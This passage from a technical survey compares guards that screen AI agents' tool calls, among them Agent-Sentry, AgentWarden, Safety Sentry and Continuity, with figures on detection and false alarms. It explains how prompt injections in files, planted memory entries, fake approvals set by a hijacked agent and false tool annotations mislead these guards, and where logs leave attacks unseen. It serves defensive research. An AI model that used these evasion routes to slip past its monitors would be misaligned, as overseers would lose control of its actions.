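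These figures again depend on the two checks making independent errors. The paper warns that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. It recommends that the second check use a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a rule about something the first model can't fake. Metadata and text are different kinds of evidence, but they can overlap, as in the hostname example.

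An extra stage also has to save more time than it takes. If the first check costs $c_A$ per call, the second costs $c_B$, and the first settles a share $a$ of calls, the average cost is

$$c_A + (1 - a)\,c_B$$

This is lower than $c_B$ only if $a > c_A / c_B$. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives this condition for chains of models. If the judge takes 1.2 seconds, running a small model first that takes 0.8 seconds saves time only if the small model settles more than two thirds of calls. A metadata rule that takes a millisecond saves time even if it settles only one call in a thousand.

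The first stage needs to be accurate as well as fast, because no later stage can correct a wrong "allow." In the independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, all 51 unauthorized file edits went through because the classifier never received them.

### Agent-Sentry

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) describes a three-stage guard against prompt injection. The guard checks only calls that have an effect, such as sending an email, and allows calls that just retrieve information.

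The guard first builds a provenance graph of the run. The user's request and each tool call are points in the graph, and an arrow runs from one point to another when the first supplied an argument to the second. The agent itself reports these sources, so the graph can be wrong (see "When the metadata is false").

**Layer 1** classifies the call from the graph without interpreting any text. In one version, XGBoost receives 17 features:

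| Group | Number of features | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | 5 | How many retrievals came before this call |
| Sources of arguments | 5 | The share of arguments that came from an untrusted tool |
| Sensitive arguments | 6 | How many sensitive values are absent from the user's request |
| Matching values | 1 | How many values appear word for word in an untrusted result |

The model estimates the probability that the call is malicious. The guard allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it to the next layer.

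The other version of Layer 1 uses 11 hand-written tests, such as whether every sensitive value appears in the user's request. A program searches labelled runs for combinations of test results that occur only on benign calls or only on malicious ones, and uses them as rules. If a call matches no rule, Layer 1 allows it.

**Layer 2** checks arguments against an allow-list of values that the same tool received in earlier benign runs. It covers values that change slowly, such as recipients, account numbers and files, but not web addresses or message text. The layer allows known values from trusted sources. It never blocks a call, so anything it can't verify goes to the last layer.

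**Layer 3** is a language-model judge that receives the user's request, the proposed call, the sources of its arguments, a few earlier calls and short excerpts from any untrusted results that supplied a value. It classifies each value as coming from ordinary content or from a passage that gives the agent instructions.

Suppose the user writes "pay the bill from bills.txt", and the file contains a new account number. Layer 1 returns an uncertain result because the account number came from an untrusted file, and Layer 2 does too because the number is new. The judge allows the payment because the user asked for it and the number is part of an ordinary bill. If the file ended with an instruction to use a different account, the first two layers would return the same results, but the judge should block the payment. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the judge can't reliably catch a fake bill that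 looks entirely normal.

#### Results on old and new runs

In the paper's main result, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with three more agents. The paper gives the share of benign runs allowed as 95.1% in the abstract and 95.4% in the introduction, but with only 126 benign runs, the difference is less than half a run.

A more important problem is that Sequeira and Iqbal built the rules and the allow-list from the same runs they used for this test. They did so to match two rival systems whose policies had been written with knowledge of the whole benchmark. They also report tests on runs that weren't used to build the guard, including some from Agent-Sentry Bench, their own larger collection of 5,380 runs. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the other figures, using 95.1% for the first row.

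| Tested on | Built from | Layer 1 | Attacks blocked | Benign runs blocked | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Rules | 94.3% | 4.9% | 19 |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from these benchmarks | Rules | 93.2% | 12.9% | 7.2 |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from these benchmarks and a tenth of Agent-Sentry Bench | XGBoost | 91.2% | 30.9% | 3.0 |
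| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Agent-Sentry Bench | Rules | 95.0% | 20.9% | 4.5 |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Agent-Sentry Bench | XGBoost | 90.9% | 35.6% | 2.6 |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from that benchmark | Rules | 95.3% | 10.7% | 8.9 |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Other runs from that benchmark | XGBoost | 96.8% | 3.6% | 27 |

The share of attacks blocked barely changes, but the false-positive rate varies from 3.6% to 35.6%. The guard does best on Agent-Sentry Bench partly because requests there usually state at least one sensitive value, such as the payee's account number. In AgentDojo, users tend to leave all of these values for the agent to find in a file or email. When a legitimate value comes from untrusted content, its provenance looks like that of an attack. Sequeira and Iqbal argue that the requests in Agent-Sentry Bench are more realistic, but if real users leave out as many values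 as AgentDojo's do, the guard will raise many more false alarms.

The detection rates also need some caution, because a run counts as blocked if the guard stops it at or before the harmful call, even if the blocked step was legitimate. The training and test runs also share attack goals. But the guard doesn't seem to depend much on how an attack is worded, since it blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks in each of three writing styles.

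#### What each layer contributes

Sequeira and Iqbal also tested parts of the system on Agent-Sentry Bench, using the XGBoost version of Layer 1.

| Configuration | Attacks blocked | Benign runs blocked | Average added delay per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 96.8% | 3.6% | 0.07 s |
| Layers 1 and 2 (decided runs only) | 96.3% | 6.3% | Under 0.01 s |
| Judge alone, tuned prompt | 95.4% | 2.0% | 2.40 s |
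| Judge alone, untuned prompt | 75.5% | 18.0% | Not reported |

Agent-Sentry's first two layers use no language model and leave only 3.1% of runs undecided. Metadata is therefore much more useful here than in Zavrak's experiment. The attacks and datasets differ, but a likely reason is that Agent-Sentry uses the source of each argument, while Zavrak's metadata included little beyond the tool's name and the length of its response.

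The judge with a tuned prompt had fewer false alarms than the whole system and blocked almost as many attacks. The main benefit of the earlier layers in this test was therefore speed. Sequeira and Iqbal also see them as protection in case an attacker manipulates the judge or the judge's prompt is poor. The untuned prompt makes the judge look especially weak, because it included an instruction not to be too paranoid and left out the worked examples.

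The judge's input includes metadata in all of these tests. Even when the judge works alone, it sees the source of each argument, so the comparison doesn't show how well a judge would do with only the text.

The average delay is low because most calls take a few milliseconds, but each call that reaches the judge takes about 1.2 seconds. The rule-based version sends 31.0% of its decisions to the judge, compared with 3.1% for XGBoost, and adds 0.74 seconds to an average run. XGBoost sends 15.0% of the shopping agent's decisions to the judge because that agent often uses legitimate values from product listings.

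The two rival systems, Progent and CaMeL, have no judge for unclear cases, and many benign runs fail under both. Progent applies written rules about which tools and values an agent may use. On Agent-Sentry Bench, it blocked 97.7% of attacks but also 30.8% of benign runs. A fixed list of allowed recipients can't correctly handle an email address that is legitimate in one task and an attacker's target in another. CaMeL plans the flow of data from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. It blocked 99.3% of attacks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but only 31.0% of benign runs succeeded, and an average run took 26.6 seconds, compared with 4.3 for Agent-Sentry with XGBoost.

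### Rules followed by a small language model

AgentWarden, which Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built for general-purpose agents, uses simpler metadata. Before a session, it limits the agent's tools to those suited to the type of task. It then checks each call in two stages:

1. Fixed rules block any use of the shell or of tools that start another agent, along with suspicious arguments and common injection phrases. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds.
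2. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters classifies the remaining calls in about 800 milliseconds. Tools that the designers consider safe, such as file reading and web search, skip this stage.

In a test with 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked 117 of 447 calls, including all 70 shell commands and all 8 attempts to start another agent. Of the other 39 blocked calls, about 22 were harmless file writes that the small model had misjudged. Sidik and Rokach attribute these errors to the model's training data, which had only 273 examples, about 95% of them calls to block. They also report that the classifier caught every dangerous call with no false alarms in a separate test of only 11 cases.

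According to the paper, 92 of 100 adversarial tasks were neutralized. AgentWarden blocked 38, and the agent's own model refused the other 54. The remaining eight produced no dangerous tool call.

On AgentDojo, AgentWarden barely helped. The attack success rate fell from 90.3% to 88.9% over 949 attacks, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 89.7%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in tool results, whereas AgentWarden checks tool calls. But a successful attack usually ends in a tool call that AgentWarden could have blocked, so this can't be the full explanation. AgentWarden's rules focus on dangerous tools, and AgentDojo's attackers mostly use ordinary ones to send money or messages. Agent-Sentry can detect more of these attacks because it checks which source supplied the recipient.

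The two results aren't directly comparable, since Sidik and Rokach ran live agents and Sequeira and Iqbal replayed recorded runs. Even so, a staged design depends on the information each stage receives. A design that applies fast rules about tool names and then a small model with little training data will miss an ordinary payment to the wrong person.

### Choosing a design

Nobody has tested all three designs on the same tool calls, so the choice depends mostly on the operator's circumstances.

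| | Adding evidence | Joint model | Staged decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | Enough to measure each detector's error rates and overlap | Many varied examples | Few if the first stage uses rules |
| Delay | That of the slowest detector, if they run together | Short for a small model | Short for most calls, longer for unclear ones |
| Explanation | The contribution of each detector | Hard to extract | The rule or judge that decided |
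| A new tool | Measure the error rates again | May need retraining | Update the rules, and send unfamiliar calls to the judge |

Labelled data is often the main constraint. When Zavrak varied the amount of training data, a content model's ROC-AUC rose from 0.584 with 1% of the labels to 0.800 with 10% and 0.944 with all of them. Agent-Sentry's XGBoost version did better than its rules on the large benchmark and worse on the small one. An operator with few labelled runs should therefore start with rules and could train a model once reviewers have labelled enough calls.

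If every call needs an answer within milliseconds, a language model can't examine all of them. A staged guard is the natural choice, as long as its first stage can decide most calls correctly on its own. An operator can check this by occasionally sending a sample of the allowed calls to the language model.

Adding up the evidence from each detector suits an organization that already has several detectors and must justify its decisions. A reviewer can see that an unknown destination multiplied the odds by 15 and ask whether that was reasonable. The final percentage is trustworthy only if someone has measured how often the detectors flag the same benign calls. Otherwise, the score may still help reviewers decide which calls to check first. A joint model's decisions are harder to question. For example, the gate in Iyer's model shows which kind of evidence had more weight, but not which fact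 made the call suspicious.

Frequent changes to an agent's tools are hardest for a model that has learned the tools' names. Zavrak's metadata model has a separate input for each known tool, so a new tool has no input until someone retrains the model. Agent-Sentry's XGBoost features are counts and fractions that don't depend on names, so it can score a new tool once someone has marked it as a retrieval or an action and, if it is a retrieval, specified whether its results are trusted. The new tool may still lead to unfamiliar sequences of calls, which Agent-Sentry can mistake for attacks. An operator who adds tools every week should expect the judge to handle more calls, and should remeasure the false-positive rate after each change.

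## How missing metadata limits detection

If a harmful call and a harmless one match in every recorded field, a guard has to give them the same score however it combines text and metadata, and more training won't separate them. A missing field therefore sets a minimum error rate for the guard.

### The smallest possible error

Let $X$ stand for everything the guard receives about a call, with $H$ for harmful and $B$ for benign. For each combination of values, the best guard gives the more likely verdict and is wrong about the remaining cases. Averaged over all calls, its error rate is

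$$\text{minimum error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{P(H \mid X),\, P(B \mid X)\}\right]$$

Suppose 1,000 uploads look identical in the log and 50 of them are harmful. The harness then starts recording each upload's destination, and a check of that field flags 45 of the harmful uploads and 19 of the benign ones.

| Policy | Harmful uploads missed | Benign uploads blocked | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
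| Allow everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Block everything | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Block a random half | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Block the uploads with a marked destination | 5 | 19 | 24 |

Without the destination, the minimum error is 5%, and the guard reaches it by allowing every leak. With the destination, the minimum is 2.4%.

Few operators would count a missed leak and a needless block equally. If a missed leak is 20 times as bad, allowing every upload gives a weighted error of 1,000 and blocking every upload gives 950, so without the destination, the guard should block them all. Recording the destination lowers the weighted error to $5 \times 20 + 19 = 119$, from 5 missed leaks and 19 needless blocks.

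A new field lowers the minimum error only if it changes some of the best guard's verdicts. If the check had marked 30 harmful uploads and 100 benign ones, most of the marked uploads would still be harmless. A guard that weighted missed harms and false alarms equally would still allow every upload and make 50 errors. An extra field can't raise the minimum, because the best guard could ignore it. But a real guard can get worse when a field is added, as Iyer's combined model did on exfiltration.

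A field can also disappear after the harness has recorded it. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Continuity*, consider a chain of security programs that pass a record of the call from one to the next. If one program drops a field, the next receives a shortened record $q(E)$ instead of the full record $E$. When the correct decision $D$ depends on the dropped field, there are two records for which

$$q(E) = q(E') \quad \text{but} \quad D(E) \neq D(E')$$

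In one example, a policy program approves a payment to a merchant's short name, and an adapter replaces the name with a bank account number. If the adapter doesn't pass on proof that the name and the number belong together, the last program receives a valid signature and a permitted operation but can't verify that the account is the merchant's. It has to recover the missing fact from a trusted source, reject the payment, or risk sending money to the wrong person.

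### A combined score with one field missing

The upload example in "Combining metadata and text in one decision" had three detectors, and together their flags gave a 60% probability of harm. If the harness doesn't record the destination, the destination's ratio of 15 drops out of the product:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 20 \times 5 = \frac{100}{999} \approx 0.10$$

Without a recorded destination, the upload's probability of harm falls to 9.1%. An upload to the company's own storage gets the same score, though it would have scored 4% if its destination had been recorded. An operator who blocks calls above 5% would stop both uploads, and one who blocks only calls above 50% would allow both.

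The guard also has to treat a blank field differently from a negative result, and a blank should normally leave the odds unchanged. If the guard's software treats "no destination recorded" as "no unknown destination found", it multiplies the odds by 0.42 and reports 4%, as if it had checked the host and recognized it.

A missing field can still help detect harm if it is more common among harmful calls. Suppose the harness fails to identify the destination for 30% of harmful calls and 10% of benign ones. A blank destination then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and the probability of harm is 23%. An operator can use this ratio only after measuring it, and it may change once attackers choose tools that leave the field empty.

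### Removing fields from recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues used AgentDojo's banking runs to test the effect of missing fields. They hid most of each trace, then restored the fields in steps and recorded which of their rules they could apply at each step.

| Fields available | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action class only | 79.2% | 44.0% | 1.80 |
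| Plus the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.92 |
| Plus a trusted source for the recipient | 70.0% | 24.0% | 2.92 |
| Plus approvals | No test possible | No test possible | – |
| Plus time and state | No test possible | No test possible | – |

The first two rows repeat the earlier comparison between the payment rule and the payee rule. Each row shows the performance of only one rule, so another rule using the same fields might have a lower error.

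The third level requires a recipient's details to come from the result of a lookup the agent actually made. This requirement made no difference in these runs, but it matters when an attacker plants a false record (see "When the metadata is false"). A test without such an attacker would therefore make this field look worthless.

The last two levels have no results because the 1,545 banking runs contain no approvals or timestamps. The experiment therefore measures the value of one field, the recipient, on a benchmark with only 25 benign banking runs. It can't show how many attacks or false alarms an approval record would prevent.

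### What the three benchmarks record

To find out how widespread the gaps are, Kekatos and colleagues counted the runs or records in which each field appears.

| Field | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |
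| Structured state before and after | None | None | None |
| Whether the action can be undone | None | None | None |

The rows for recipients and objects don't directly measure lost metadata, because some runs have nothing to record. A run that only searches for a hotel has no recipient, so 38.8% doesn't mean that the harness lost the recipient in the other 61.2%. The rows marked "None" show missing metadata more clearly, because every action happens at some time and every change has a state before and after it.

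Because approvals were missing, the five general rules in the replay study worked like a list of risky tool names. Their results therefore don't show how well such rules would work where users do approve actions.

### Why approvals are missing

The data could lack approvals only because the program missed messages in which users gave permission. To check this, Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages as well as the tool names.

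In AgentDojo, there was nothing to find. Each of the 6,899 runs has exactly one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. An approval is a reply to a proposed action, and the user never gets a turn in which to reply. (The 4.6% of runs with a "confirmation" can't be replies to a proposal either.)

STAC's users get more turns, 2.61 on average. A loose keyword search found language of approval in 70 of its 483 chains, up from 6 when the search covered only tool names. A stricter search found it in 39. But the approval came before the harmful step, where it could have affected a guard's decision, in only 3 chains (0.6%). STAC's attacks work by inserting the harmful step without returning to the user.

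For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues ran the same count on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything.

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 6,899 | 483 | 1,980 |
| Average user turns per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

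Users gave an approval in 1,039 τ-bench runs, with the share ranging from 46.5% to 65.4% of runs across the four combinations of two domains and two models. In all 1,039, the user was answering an agent message that contained no tool call, so the approvals were replies to proposals, not initial instructions. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval, so a program that looked only at tool calls would have missed them all.

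The comparison shows that approvals appear when the conversation gives the user a chance to approve. Adding an approval column to AgentDojo's log wouldn't help, because the column would stay empty. Even in τ-bench, many approvals are missing. About 88.7% of its runs change something, and the search found no approval in roughly four in ten of those. Either the agent didn't ask or the user agreed in words the search missed.

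The approvals in τ-bench are written as sentences, so a guard would still have to work out which action a "yes" covers. τ-bench also has no attacks, so researchers can't use it to measure how much approvals improve detection. Kekatos and colleagues suggest building a benchmark that combines τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attack labels.

### Twelve fields to record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event have twelve fields. Each one supports a different kind of check, as these examples illustrate:

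| Field | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Is the user's consent still recent enough? |
| `actor` | Did the user, this agent or another agent start the action? |
| `tool` | Does the task need this tool? |
| `action` | Does the call read, delete, pay or send? |
| `object` | Does the approval cover this particular file? |
| `recipient` | May this person have the data? |
| `source` | Which lookup or message supplied the account number? |
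| `approval_id` | Which approval, if any, covers this call? |
| `session_id` | Was this payee known before the present session? |
| `state_before` | Was logging on before the call? |
| `state_after` | Did an earlier call turn it off? |
| `trust_domain` | Did the value come from the bank's records or an outsider's email? |

Current benchmarks record the tool and action, and sometimes the object and recipient. They have no real timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains.

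A timestamp makes it possible to write rules about elapsed time. One of the paper's examples allows data to leave only if the user has consented within the past 24 hours:

$$\square\, \forall o.\,(\mathit{export}(o) \rightarrow \blacklozenge_{[0,24\,\text{h}]}\, \mathit{consent}(o))$$

An export made 12 hours after consent passes the check, but an identical export made after 48 hours fails. Without timestamps, the log shows only that the consent came first, so the guard can't distinguish the two exports. Other example rules limit a device to two operations in six hours and make an authorization expire after eight hours. The monitoring software applied all of these rules correctly to test logs that Kekatos and colleagues wrote themselves. This shows that the rules work as intended, but not how many real attacks they would catch.

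The `state_after` field doesn't exist until a tool call has run, so a guard can use it to judge later calls but not the call that caused the change. This contradicts the paper's claim that recording the fields takes little work because the harness has all of them when it calls a tool.

The list also has no fields for data type or permission scope, which other guards depend on. Both would need to come from separate labels or settings. A log could contain all twelve fields without showing whether a file holds public notes or medical records.

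### When memory lookups leave no record

The way an agent's software is built can affect whether its logs contain a warning sign. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) studies attacks in which an outsider gets false information into an agent's memory and the agent later acts on it. For example, an attacker might plant their email address in the memory, and the agent might send a report to it weeks later.

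The detector that Leong tested looks for a memory lookup followed by a message to someone. Whether it can find this sequence depends on how the memory reaches the model:

| | Agent looks it up | Software inserts it automatically |
|---|---|---|
| First event | The agent calls a memory tool | The harness adds saved text to the prompt |
| Entry in the tool-call log | `recall_fact` | None |
| Second event | The agent sends the email | The agent sends the email |
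| Entry in the tool-call log | `send_email` | `send_email` |

When a logged lookup was the only way to get the attacker's address, the lookup appeared before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks that Leong examined. This is nearly true by definition, since the agent couldn't send anything to an address it didn't have. The 289 attacks came from only 87 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 289 independent cases. If the agent can guess the address or find it elsewhere, it may skip the lookup.

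In one comparison using GPT-4.1, the sequence appeared in all 80 successful attacks with logged lookups and in none of the 141 with automatic insertion. This shows that an attack can succeed without leaving the sequence in the log. It doesn't show how often attackers would evade detection in practice, because the experiment kept the attacker's address out of the searchable memory in the second condition, making it impossible for the agent to look it up.

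Logging every lookup still doesn't solve the detection problem, because people often ask agents to look up a contact and write to them, which produces the same sequence as an attack. Across 13 models and 4,160 runs, the detector flagged between 24.7% and 57.6% of benign runs. Even if it caught every attack, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.7 to 4.0. Leong calculates that if one run in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85% of the flags would be correct.

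Adding a check on the recipient helped, but not enough. A rule against all outside recipients flagged all 129 legitimate business emails to outsiders, and one that also required a lookup still flagged 45% of them. An earlier version of the paper recommended the lookup sequence as a first filter, but Leong withdrew that recommendation. A lookup record is more useful for tracing where an address came from, which a guard can then compare with the user's own contacts.

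### Logging more, and where the guard runs

Operators can make automatic insertion visible by logging it as its own event. Leong notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions already define separate records for retrieval, memory operations and tool executions, and that ready-made software can produce the records for common retrieval frameworks. Because a convention only defines a format, the operator still has to check that the agent's software produces these records and that the guard receives them before the next call runs.

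A fact may also exist somewhere in the system without reaching the guard. Errico's AARM specification compares four places to put one:

| Location of the guard | What it receives | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Calls, results and tool schemas | The user's request, unless the agent's software passes it on |
| Inside the agent's software | The request, the conversation, memory and calls | Calls made by code that bypasses the guard |
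| The operating system | Opened files, network connections and started programs | The request and the meaning of the action |
| The agent vendor's service | Whatever the vendor provides | Depends on the vendor |

A guard in the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but it can't check whether sending a file fits what the user asked for. Errico therefore recommends using it only as a second layer. A gateway can make this check well only if the agent's software sends it the user's original request at the start of the session. Ensuring that the software does so may improve detection more than a better classifier would.

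### Assuming the worst or inferring the value

Some fields will still be blank when a call arrives. The simplest response is to assume the most dangerous value. The Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat tools without annotations as destructive and able to interact with external entities. Under AARM, the guard must likewise assume the highest sensitivity level in use when it can't classify data from a label on the source, a pattern match or a rule about the tool.

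This prevents a blank field from counting as permission, but it doesn't make harmful and harmless calls any easier to distinguish. If the guard assumed that every upload in the earlier example went to a stranger, and its policy forbade that, it would stop all 50 leaks and all 950 legitimate uploads. The defaults interrupt fewer harmless calls when the policy allows some calls even under the worst assumption, such as sending public documents to an unknown host. Neither specification includes measurements of how many harmless calls its defaults would interrupt.

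Inferring a missing value can preserve more useful work. Yan's classifier, for example, identified the main action of 90% of tools from their names, descriptions and schemas. But if the guard computes its guess only from the recorded fields, two calls with identical fields get identical guesses. A good guess can bring the guard closer to the minimum error possible with those fields, but it can't lower that minimum.

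Unlike a guess or a default, looking up the missing value adds a new fact, such as who owns a host. When a lookup takes milliseconds, it should come first.

### Training with some fields hidden

A learned guard may behave unpredictably if a field that was always present in training is suddenly blank. A common remedy in machine learning is to hide fields at random during training, so the model also learns to score incomplete calls. For a call with other fields $x$ and a hidden destination $d$, the correct score is an average over the possible destinations:

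$$P(H \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(H \mid x, d)$$

In the example with 1,000 uploads, 64 have a marked destination and 45 of those are harmful, while 936 are unmarked and 5 of those are harmful. The average is

$$\frac{64}{1000} \times \frac{45}{64} + \frac{936}{1000} \times \frac{5}{936} = 0.05$$

A well-trained model would give an upload with no recorded destination a 5% chance of being harmful, between the 70% for marked destinations and the 0.5% for unmarked ones. This estimate is right only if destinations are missing as randomly in use as they were in training. If attackers prefer tools that leave the destination blank, 5% is too low.

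None of the guards described here has been tested with randomly hidden fields. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It trained one guard on some records with a note about the user's preferences and others without one, then trained a second version on only the records without a note.

| Training records | Accuracy on 1,140 cases without a note | Accuracy on 296 cases with a note |
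|---|---|---|
| 7,767, of which 1,535 have a note | 91.9% | 87.5% |
| 6,232, none with a note | 90.2% | 74.3% |

Learning to use the note did not make the guard worse when the note was absent. This is encouraging for mixed training, but a note about preferences is quite different from a destination or an approval record.

### Asking the user

Safety Sentry is a model with 4 billion parameters that chooses between executing a call, asking the user and refusing. Its training rules separate harmful actions from incomplete ones. Under these rules, the model should refuse an attempt to steal credentials. It should ask the user when a payment has no amount, a shared file has no recipient, or a request is to delete "the report" and two files have that name.

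The model assigns probabilities $p_E$, $p_A$ and $p_R$ to executing, asking and refusing. It refuses if $p_R$ is the highest. Otherwise it calculates

$$q_E = \frac{p_E}{p_E + p_A}$$

and executes the call if $q_E$ is at least a threshold $\tau$. An operator can raise $\tau$ to get more questions and fewer unapproved actions, without retraining the model. The best balance between the two kinds of error was at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing service.

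Chen and colleagues tested the guard on 1,436 steps, most of them from business software running on their own servers or from existing benchmarks of tool use. The over-ask rate is the share of calls the guard should have executed but asked about, and the under-ask rate is the share it should have asked about but executed.

| Guard | Accuracy | Over-ask rate | Under-ask rate | Harmful calls refused |
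|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |

The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules as the test, while the other models were only prompted. On an email service absent from its training data, Safety Sentry's over-ask rate rose to 16.5%, and its accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.7.

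A smaller test removed a key detail, such as a name or a spending limit, from the note about the user in 100 cases where the right decision depended on that note. Annotators then relabelled the cases, since a call that was fine with the full note might need a question without the detail. Accuracy fell from 87% to 84%, and the under-ask rate rose from 5.7% to 8.9%. The guard usually detected that it no longer had enough information, but it sometimes went ahead anyway. When notes were outdated or contradictory, accuracy was 81% and the under-ask rate was 12%.

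Each check added 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent needed for a step. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds but gave no reason or question. These times don't include waiting for the user, which probably takes longer. If the guard asked about all 1,000 uploads in the earlier example, 950 of the questions would be about harmless ones. With the destination recorded, it could ask about only the 64 marked uploads, 45 of which are leaks. Users are more likely to keep reading the questions if most of them are relevant.

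### Deferring the call

The guard can wait for a missing fact that may arrive soon. Under AARM, a guard must defer a call when a rule refers to a field that is still blank, when equally important rules conflict, or when its confidence is too low. The harness then pauses the call while software or a person supplies the missing information.

When a call is paused, Errico requires the guard to defer any later call that needs its result, and recommends letting unrelated calls continue. If too many calls are waiting, the guard must deny new ones. By default, the guard also denies a call that waits too long, and the specification forbids running the call just because time has expired.

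Deferring a call is useful when someone can find out the missing fact, such as whether a colleague has approved a change. It would achieve little if the harness never records the field, because every such call would wait until it timed out. The specification gives no measurements of how long calls wait or how many time out.

### Refusing calls with incomplete evidence

The strictest response is to require complete evidence for every consequential call. In Zheng and Yang's system, Continuity, each such call must carry signed records of who authorized it, where its arguments came from and how any program changed them. Ordinary code checks the records and, if any are missing, rejects the call or sends it for human review. A call can still use a value from an outside document if a trusted validator has approved that exact value for that exact field.

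Zheng and Yang tested this on synthetic cases: 2,560 attacks (covering 32 kinds of fault), 700 benign tasks, and 200 ambiguous tasks with an outside value that no validator had approved.

| Configuration | Attacks that caused harm | Benign tasks completed | Ambiguous tasks sent for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy check only | 96.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy check with provenance | 84.4% | 100% | 100% |
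| Policy check with a final check before execution | 65.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Continuity | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The median time to produce the signed records of each step, verify them, issue a permit and carry out the action was 7.17 milliseconds. Verification alone took a median of 4.21 milliseconds. This is much faster than a language model, although the actions ran only in a simulated environment.

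The perfect scores show that the software enforces its rules. As the paper says, they don't estimate how well it would stop real attackers, because the software's two designers, both founders of a security company, chose the faults and built the checks to catch them. Every benign task came with all the evidence it needed, so the test also couldn't show how many legitimate calls the system would reject when records are missing.

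In the registry sample described in "Using tool identity to classify an action", 58.8% of tools had no annotations, so a client that refused to run unannotated tools would lose more than half of the sample. Before enforcing such a rule, an operator can estimate how many legitimate calls it would block by logging the calls it would refuse, while still letting them run, and checking which were legitimate.

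## When the metadata is false

A false field can mislead a guard more than a blank one because the guard treats it as evidence. In the earlier upload example, losing the destination lowered the guard's estimated probability of harm from 60% to 9%. If an attacker got the unknown host onto the list of company hosts, the estimate would be only 4%. How much a guard can rely on a field therefore depends on who wrote it.

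### Who writes each field

| Writer | Fields | What could be false | How a guard can use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness | The tool called, the arguments sent, the order and time of calls, permission settings, approvals from its own dialog | Little, unless the software has a bug or someone has broken into it | As grounds for allowing a call |
| The tool's author | Name, description, schema, annotations | All of them, through dishonesty or carelessness | According to how far the operator trusts the author |
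| The agent | The stated source of a value, the stated reason for a call | Anything, if an attacker has hijacked the agent | After checking them against the harness's records |
| Outside content | Names, addresses and claims in emails, files and web pages | Anything | Not as grounds for allowing a call |

An accurate record can still contain a false statement. The harness may correctly log that an email gave a new account number for a supplier, but this doesn't show that the number belongs to the supplier. How far a tool result is trusted should therefore depend on which tool returned it. Sequeira and colleagues trust a mail client's own contacts and drafts but not the emails and attachments it retrieves, which strangers may have written. They also assume that the harness keeps accurate records and that nobody alters content on its way to the agent.

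Approvals can also be faked. If a deletion tool has an argument named `confirmed`, a hijacked agent can set it to true without asking anyone, because the agent writes the arguments. *When Neither Side Confirms* counts a confirmation only if the decision comes from outside the model. Under MCP, a server can ask the user for confirmation through the client, but only if the client supports such requests. If it doesn't, the specification leaves open whether the server should go ahead or refuse.

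### Whether to use untrusted annotations

MCP's developers disagreed about the value of tool annotations before the protocol adopted them. According to the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a hint it can't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

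The post is more permissive, arguing that a hint can be useful to a policy engine even if it is sometimes wrong, as long as the engine also checks other signals. The specification compromises by calling every annotation a hint, treating it as untrusted by default, and letting each client weigh it using the information it has about the server.

Both positions hold that a client shouldn't skip a confirmation just because an unknown server calls its tool read-only. When an operator needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the post recommends network controls or a sandbox. The remaining disagreement is mostly about hints that would make a client more careful.

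Falsely marking a tool as safe is a more serious error than falsely marking it as dangerous. If a server marks a file-deleting tool as read-only and the client relies on that label, the files may be gone before the user can object. Marking a harmless search tool as destructive only causes an unnecessary warning, though people stop reading warnings when many of them are unnecessary.

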